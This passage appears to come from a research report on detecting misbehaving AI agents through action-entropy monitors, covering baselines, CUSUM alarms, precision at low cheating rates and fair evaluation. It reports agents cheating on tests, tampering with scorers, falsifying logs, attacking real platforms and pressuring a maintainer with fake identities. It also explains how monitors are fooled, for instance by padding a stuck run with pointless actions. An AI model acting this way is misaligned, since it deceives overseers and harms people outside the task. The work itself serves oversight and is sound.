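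However, this is weak evidence against entropy. With only three versions, the damage scores would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The damage measure divides each reward by its starting value, and in one run the gap between the two rewards reached −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues blame the damage partly on compressed entropy, but they measured hardly any compression, and their proof implies that a stronger penalty raises entropy. They also measured the entropy of written answers, not of an agent's actions.

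### Does reward leave a mark on entropy?

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence that reward narrows a model's behavior most on the tasks where it was given. The paper studies contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in the training data, so that a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. The researchers deliberately included some questions from four mathematics and logic tests in reinforcement learning, kept the others out, and then tried to tell the two groups apart.

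After training, the models put nearly all the probability on a single option for many of the tokens in their answers. This drop in entropy was larger on questions the models had been rewarded for answering during training than on new ones. But Tao and colleagues call entropy "unreliable" as a direct signal of contamination, because it could also be low on questions the model had never seen.

They got better results by questioning the model further. Their method works in three steps:

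1. The model answers a question, and the software records the entropy at each token.
2. The model sees its own answer and has to solve the problem in a different way.
3. The software compares the two sequences of entropies. If they are very similar, the model has probably kept to a path that training rewarded.

The average AUROC was 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for another, while methods based on the probability of the text mostly scored close to 0.5. Limiting the calculation to the three most likely tokens at each step barely reduced the score, which matters because many services return only a few token probabilities.

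If training had rewarded an exploit, a similar test might show that the model struggles to do anything else in that situation. But the model would also struggle if training had rewarded one good solution. The test therefore detects a habit without showing whether it is acceptable. The researchers in this study had added the contaminated questions themselves, so the contamination was not misconduct by the model. The method also requires a second answer from the model, so it could not run on an action log alone.

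### What ATBench counts as unsafe

Traces with safety labels allow a more direct test of detectors. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,000 such traces, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. A language model generated the traces, and five human reviewers audited them all. They average nine turns and together use 1,954 different tools.

The word "unsafe" covers much more here than misalignment. Li and colleagues sort the causes of unsafe runs into four groups:

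- **The user** asks for something harmful, or the request contains malicious instructions.
- **The agent's surroundings** mislead it, for example through false information or hidden instructions on a web page.
- **A tool** has a malicious description, does something harmful when used or returns corrupted results.
- **The agent itself** fails, through invented facts, flawed reasoning, a poor choice of tool or a departure from what the task intended.

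Only the agent's own failures come close to misalignment, and even these include honest mistakes. In some of the unsafe traces, the harm is entirely in what the agent writes, such as misleading advice or private information, so a count of its actions would look normal.

In the state-machine study by Cho and colleagues, ATBench was the dataset with safety labels. A high score on ATBench does not show that entropy can detect unsafe behaviour, because the study's main predictor used many features besides variety, such as message lengths and error rates. Researchers would have to test entropy alone before crediting it with the result.

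How Li and colleagues built the traces also allows other explanations. They wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. In the safe version, the risk is absent, or the agent resists it or handles it correctly. An agent that refuses to continue may leave a shorter trace, and one that checks a claim first makes an extra call. In one unsafe trace, hidden instructions lead the agent to post an unchecked summary to the chat service Discord. A classifier could learn to flag the missing check without using any general measure of variety.

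The task was hard even for a strong model that read each trace in full. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score among the models that Li and colleagues tested, at 76.7%, but calling every trace unsafe would score 66.4%. If a classifier that sees mostly labels and lengths does much better, it may have learned quirks of the generated data. Some of what a model learns from that data does transfer, since training a small model on 2,000 further traces from the same generator raised its accuracy on real agent records from 81.0% to 87.6%. But that model read the content of the traces, so its improvement is weak evidence about action counts.

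ATBench also cannot show how early an alarm comes, because each label applies to a whole trace rather than a single step. The null result for tool entropy on MALT does not provide the missing evidence, because it concerned agents that gave up, not unsafe ones.

### What exposed two real incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent's task was to break into a piece of test software and retrieve some data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board of their own. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring system worked. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that a mistake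 in the benchmark had made impossible.

These agents did not settle into a routine after finding an exploit. Within hours, they found a general way to produce the required proof without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the proof, so they spent days on large projects to deceive or tamper with the evaluation. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments and noted in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts".

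This complicates the argument that misaligned copies will act alike, because agents that divide up the work can become more varied as a group while they pursue a single aim. The agents' messages did converge in subject. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack, but METR had to classify their content to find this out.

METR's review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so it doesn't establish what first exposed the attack. METR reconstructed the events from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It doesn't mention any measure of action diversity in its summary of this work. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified the record on a small scale, and any statistic computed from those logs would include the false entries.

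Security monitoring exposed an agent's misconduct in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models had internet access and some safety filters were off. On 28 July 2026, the monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

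Automated scans and manual review then identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, the agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. In an October follow-up, AISI examined why Mythos 5 had pursued this attack.

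A diversity measure might detect a sudden widening of actions like this one, but it could also miss it, because an agent in a cybersecurity exercise already has reason to probe systems and write attack code. The important change was from a simulated target to real people, which a count of action types may not show. The alarm that worked responded to a particular kind of network traffic, not to the variety of the agent's actions.

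That alarm still came three days after the unsanctioned behaviour started on 25 July. AISI attributes the delay to its reliance on general security monitoring and is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run.

Anthropic also relied on transcript content when it searched for incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. In four known cases, a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet during what the instructions described as a simulation. Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, but it could not have found misconduct that left no sign of internet access.

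### How often agents cheat in tests

The rate of misconduct limits how precise any alarm for it can be. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports rates for one broad kind of misconduct, cheating on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.

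The rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests. The last column applies the invented monitor from the start, which catches 60% of bad runs and falsely flags 10% of good ones:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Share of alarms that would be correct |
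|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 91% |

An operator who switches to a better-behaved model should therefore expect a larger share of false alarms from the same monitor.

Gray Swan designed these scenarios to test whether agents cheat, so the rates may differ from those in everyday work. The scenarios also cover only one kind of misconduct. An operator still has to estimate the rate of misconduct on the agent's own tasks to know how precise an alarm would be. That requires people or other software to inspect a sample of runs, including runs that raised no alarm.

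## How would a diversity monitor be built and tested?

A diversity monitor labels the actions in an agent's log, measures how varied the recent ones are, and raises an alarm when that variety stays above or below its normal level. The calculations are simple, but deciding what counts as normal is harder, and a mistake there causes false alarms or missed failures.

### Labels and groups

The team first sorts tool calls into action types. If an engineer later splits the label "bash" into "search", "edit" and "test", measured diversity will jump even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed, so the team needs a new baseline after each change to the labels. The team should also log every call's arguments, result, errors and cost, because anyone investigating an alarm will need them.

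New tools can also cause false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied detectors of agents hijacked by instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output. One detector combined a count for each tool with ten general features, including tool diversity and immediate repeats. When the researchers hid all the tool names, as if every tool were new, the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 19% to 66%. With about half the tools hidden, it had already lost its advantage over a version that used only the general features. A team can therefore track the share of calls that go to tools in the baseline, and trust alarms less when that share falls.

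The next step is to group runs by task type and harness. Suppose repair runs average 1.9 bits of action entropy and documentation runs average 1.2. If documentation grows from 10% to 50% of runs, the overall average falls from 1.83 to 1.55 bits, even though the agent handles each type of task as it did before.

The team should assign runs to groups by the user's request, not by the agent's actions. Otherwise, a repair agent that stopped testing its work might end up in the documentation group, where its behaviour would look normal.

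The direction of a signal can also differ between groups. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that failed without any error message. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, but failed retail runs were slightly shorter. Splitting runs into more groups avoids mixing such cases but leaves fewer runs for each baseline.

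### A baseline that stays current

AWS's guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent as a baseline. Ideally, the baseline contains only runs that people or later outcomes have confirmed as good. Otherwise, if a third of the baseline runs contain loops, looping will look normal.

A model update makes the old baseline unreliable. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a monitor calibrated on one model and used on another with the same tasks and tools flagged 75% of healthy runs. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, but recalibrating it on the new model raised this to 0.885. A team can avoid an unmonitored period after an update by running the new version on typical tasks before release and recalibrating the monitor on those runs.

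Users' prompts, the documents a system retrieves, its tools and its refusal policies can change as well as its model, according to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026). If the team records the date of every such change, it can check whether an alarm coincides with one.

AWS also advises updating the baseline weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. This prevents false alarms when an agent's work changes for good reasons, but it can hide a slow decline. If entropy falls by 0.02 bits a week and the baseline follows it, each week looks normal even though entropy falls by about 1 bit over a year. A second, fixed baseline from a period that people have checked would show the decline.

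### The length of the window

The monitor calculates entropy over a window of recent calls. A short window responds quickly to changes but gives noisy readings. For an agent that chooses evenly and independently among four action types, eight-call readings average 1.68 bits instead of the true 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. A single reading of 1.4 bits would therefore be little evidence that this agent's actions had become less diverse.

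Overlapping windows can also make one odd moment look like a lasting change. If an eight-call window moves forward one call at a time, each call affects eight readings in a row. Separate windows avoid this, but they give only one reading in a ten-step run, and most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed took no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. For such agents, the monitor can take one reading per run and compare readings across runs. It would then detect a change in the deployment, but too late to help the first runs affected.

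Arigbabu suggests that effective agents often search broadly at first and then narrow their search as evidence builds up. The monitor should therefore compare an agent's third window with the third windows of similar runs.

### Detecting a lasting change

A standard way to detect a lasting shift is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. To detect falls in entropy, the monitor computes

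S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + baseline − H_t − k)

where H_t is the latest entropy reading and S starts at zero. The allowance k makes the sum ignore small shortfalls. An alarm sounds when S reaches a chosen level. With a baseline of 1.9 bits, k = 0.1 and an alarm level of 0.8, three falling readings give:

| Reading | Entropy | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
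| 3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The alarm sounds at the third reading. If the entropy had returned to 1.9 after the first reading, the sum would have shrunk by 0.1 per reading and reached zero after three more readings. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses CUSUM on the entropy of prompts to detect sustained rises rather than brief spikes. The last time the sum was zero is also an estimate of when the change began.

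A mirrored sum detects rises:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + H_t − baseline − k)

With the same settings, readings of 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 bits would give running totals of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the alarm would again sound at the third. An agent with only four action types can never exceed 2 bits, so its upward alarm could never sound, because 2 − 1.9 − 0.1 = 0. Detecting erratic behaviour in such an agent requires finer labels or another measure, such as transition entropy.

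A baseline measured over longer windows would cause false alarms. For the agent that chooses evenly, with a baseline of 2 bits from long runs, the sum would grow by about 0.22 with each eight-call reading, and the alarm would sound after roughly four readings.

Even with the correct baseline of 1.68 bits, random variation would set off the alarm about once every 50 readings. Doubling the alarm level to 1.6 would reduce this to once every several hundred readings, but the monitor would respond more slowly. In the table above, the sum would still be only 1.2 after three readings.

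*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that, for a given false-alarm rate, no detector can reduce its average delay below a certain minimum. CUSUM approaches that minimum when the statistics before and after the change are known, but for agents they rarely are. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classic methods for setting the alarm level often assume a simple or known baseline distribution, which is impractical for generative AI. A team can instead replay healthy runs that it kept out of the baseline and choose an alarm level that only a few of them reach.

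*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* set its thresholds this way. Its CUSUM tracked errors in predicting the agent's next step, not action entropy, but an entropy monitor would probably share two of its weaknesses. It missed slow drift away from the goal, and it performed poorly on failures that left little time to react. In one outside collection of runs, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their onset. The monitor's AUROC there was 0.745, but at the threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8% of failures.

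Entropy does not depend on which actions are common, so the monitor should also compare each action type's share with the baseline, for example with a chi-squared test.

### How many alarms are right?

Suppose a detector catches 60% of misconduct and falsely flags 5% of good runs. These figures are assumptions, not results for any diversity monitor. The table applies them to 10,000 runs at the lowest and highest cheating rates that InternetUA reported from Gray Swan's tests:

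| | 0.8% of runs involve cheating | 62.8% of runs involve cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 80 | 6,280 |
| Correct alarms | 48 | 3,768 |
| False alarms | 496 | 186 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 95% |

For half its alarms to be correct at the lower rate, the detector could flag only about one good run in 200.

Tests of real detectors show the same effect. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, the detector that combined tool counts with general features had an AUROC of 0.879. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, which is about 12 false alarms for each correct one. This share, the detector's precision, ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions were hard to distinguish from attacks. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless sessions used in the test.

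A monitor with a low false-alarm rate per call can still have a high rate per run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector of tool calls that leak information. Its threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless calls, but it flagged at least one call in 59% of the runs in which the agent refused to leak. An operator who stopped each run at the first flag would have stopped most of these runs.

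### Asking a person or stopping the run

The right alarm threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes two ways to choose it. The operator can catch as many bad runs as possible within a fixed limit on false alarms, or weigh the benefit of each catch against the harm of each mistake. AUROC accounts for neither the limit nor the downsides of intervening. Even when false alarms stay within the limit on average, one group of tasks can have far more of them, so each large group needs its own check.

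In the example with 0.8% cheating, the detector raises 544 alarms. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 91 hours to review them all, or nearly two hours for each case of cheating found. That may be worthwhile if cheating does serious harm. Stopping every flagged run automatically would end about ten good runs for each bad one.

Naagarajan and Streif reach a similar conclusion for their detector, which reads the model's internal activations. With a 10% false-alarm rate, 25% of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. They recommend using the detector to rank runs for human review. They also warn that someone could use a detector that needs little compute to discard failed runs quietly, so the alarms should remain in the audit trail.

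Too many false alarms also wear reviewers down. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. AWS recommends sending performance alarms to automated investigation, alarms about unusual behaviour to a person, and security alarms straight to incident responders. A change in diversity belongs with unusual behaviour unless other evidence points to a security problem.

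The harness also has options between review and a full stop, such as pausing before an irreversible action, asking the user a question, or returning to an earlier step and trying again. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, going back and telling the agent which check had failed recovered 45% of failed runs, compared with 16% for simply trying again. Over all 120 runs, the first method raised task success from 52% to 73% without breaking any correct run.

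Those interventions followed precise checks, such as recalculating a total from the tool results, whereas a diversity alarm can show the agent only that its pattern of actions is unusual. Retrying did not usually help when a tool was broken or the agent was looping. The benefit came from ending the run early, after 10 steps instead of 30 in the loop tests.

### Signals that settle an ambiguous reading

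Before acting on an alarm, an operator can check whether the agent is making progress. These interpretations follow from how agents work, and no study has tested the whole set together:

| Signal | Suggests useful work | Suggests a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| New information per step | results contain facts the agent did not have | results repeat what it has already seen |
| Change in task state | files or records change and more tests pass | nothing changes, or changes undo each other |
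| Errors | errors are rare, or the agent responds to them | the same error keeps returning |
| Cost | spending fits the progress made | spending rises without progress |
| Dependence on input | actions change when the task changes | the agent follows the same routine for unrelated tasks |

An agent that runs eight searches in a row is probably researching if each returns new documents, and probably stuck if the results stop changing while the cost keeps rising. Similarly, high diversity is probably useful exploration if an agent tries many tools while more and more tests pass.

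None of these signals is conclusive, and a misaligned agent can make steady progress towards the wrong goal.

Some signals require access to the model. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) measures how the entropy, or uncertainty, of a model's text changes after each tool call. A fall in entropy may mean the result was informative, but Xu and colleagues sometimes also found very low entropy after false records and error messages, so an operator also needs to see which action the model favours.

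*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) estimates, without using the model's probabilities, how uncertain a web agent is about its intention, its next action and the change it expects on the page. These estimates can supplement a log of page changes by showing whether the agent had a stable expectation of what would change.

A direct check, where the task allows one, is likely to be more useful than any of these statistics. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* compared recalculating totals with using its behavioural monitor on the same runs. Recalculation caught 60% of failures and flagged none of 63 successful runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 11. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the share of failures caught by direct checks to 96%. Such checks work only when someone can specify the required calls or the correct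 calculation, which is often impossible for open-ended work.

### Agent drift: advice, simulation and tests

Operators have little tested guidance. NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI in 2025. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. The AWS page gives no test results for the baseline periods or update schedules it recommends.

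Research on "agent drift", a gradual change in an agent's behaviour, offers more detailed rules but often relies on simulation. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into one stability index, including how often agents choose each tool and in what order. The first 20 interactions set the baseline, and each later score covers a window of 50 interactions. An alarm sounds when the index falls below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

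In Rath's 847 simulated workflows, drifting systems completed 51% of tasks and stable ones completed 87%. These figures don't measure how real agents behave. The index also includes how often people had to intervene, so the link between low scores and more interventions is partly built in.

The alarm rule may also be too slow. Three non-overlapping windows would take 150 interactions, more than the median workflow of 127. If the windows overlap heavily, they share most of their data, so waiting for three in a row adds little protection against chance alarms.

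*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) shows in a 300-step simulation that an agent's mix of tools can shift substantially without breaking any rule. This is a good reason to monitor behaviour as well as forbidden actions, but the simulation does not show how often such shifts happen or whether they cause harm.

*Measuring What Persists* (2026) argues that human quality ratings detect drift late and that operators need an earlier signal that shows what is changing and requires no access to the model's internals. Action entropy can be computed without that access, and the action counts behind it help show what is changing. Tests on real runs are needed to determine whether action entropy changes before quality falls.

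### A fair test

A fair test keeps some tasks and tools out of the data used to build the monitor. Abbasi and colleagues found that none of their detectors trained on one benchmark ranked runs from another better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second benchmark, where five fixed attack strings were enough to separate almost all hijacked runs from harmless ones. A high score on familiar data can therefore come from quirks of the benchmark. The monitor's builders must also fix its threshold before they see the test runs.

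The monitor then has to beat simpler methods, or it adds complexity without improving detection. One simple method is to flag every run, which had a slightly higher F1 score than the runtime monitor that Cho and colleagues tested on SWE-agent. Another is to count steps, which gave an AUROC of 0.716 in Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service study, compared with 0.670 for a detector of repeated cycles. Researchers should also compare the monitor with an exact-repeat detector, and compare attempts at the same task so that recognising hard tasks doesn't inflate the monitor's score.

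Researchers should measure lead time separately. For each correct alarm, they should report how many calls the agent had yet to make, how much money it had yet to spend, and whether it had already done any irreversible harm. They should feed the log to the monitor one call at a time, because the total length of a run is not available to a live monitor.

Testers should also report results separately for each type of failure. On nine sets of real runs, the monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* caught between 48% and 100% of loops but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. An overall average would depend mainly on the mix of failures in the test. At a minimum, a test of action diversity should separate loops, erratic behaviour, wrong answers after an ordinary run, and deliberate cheating.

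Rare failures require large tests. If agents cheat in 0.8% of runs, researchers need about 6,250 runs to expect 50 cases. They can add bad runs to the test to measure recall, but must then recalculate precision for the rate expected in deployment. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, bad runs made up between 16% and 86% of the test data, and no evaluation varied that share.

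### Keeping the measure out of the reward

Training agents to stay within the monitor's normal range would weaken the monitor, because an agent can change its action counts without doing better work. For example, a stuck agent that reruns one test eight times has an action entropy of zero. If it learns to add a pointless search, read and edit after each test, its entropy rises to 2 bits and the low-diversity alarm does not trigger, although the agent is still stuck and now wastes more calls.

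The nearest experimental evidence is a study by Abbasi and colleagues, which shows how easily a signal can fail when the monitored side controls it. Several of the detectors in the study relied on the length of tool results, which an attacker can control. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text, one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3% and another's from 68% to zero. They did not test whether the longer attacks would still have fooled the agent, and no model learned to do this through training.

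Choosing between model versions can have a similar effect. If a team repeatedly discards versions that set off the alarm, it keeps the versions that work well, but also any that fail without changing their action counts. A developer may still have good reasons to reward varied actions during training, such as encouraging exploration. In that case, the deployed monitor should rely more on signals that are harder to fake, such as whether the required records changed and the tests passed.
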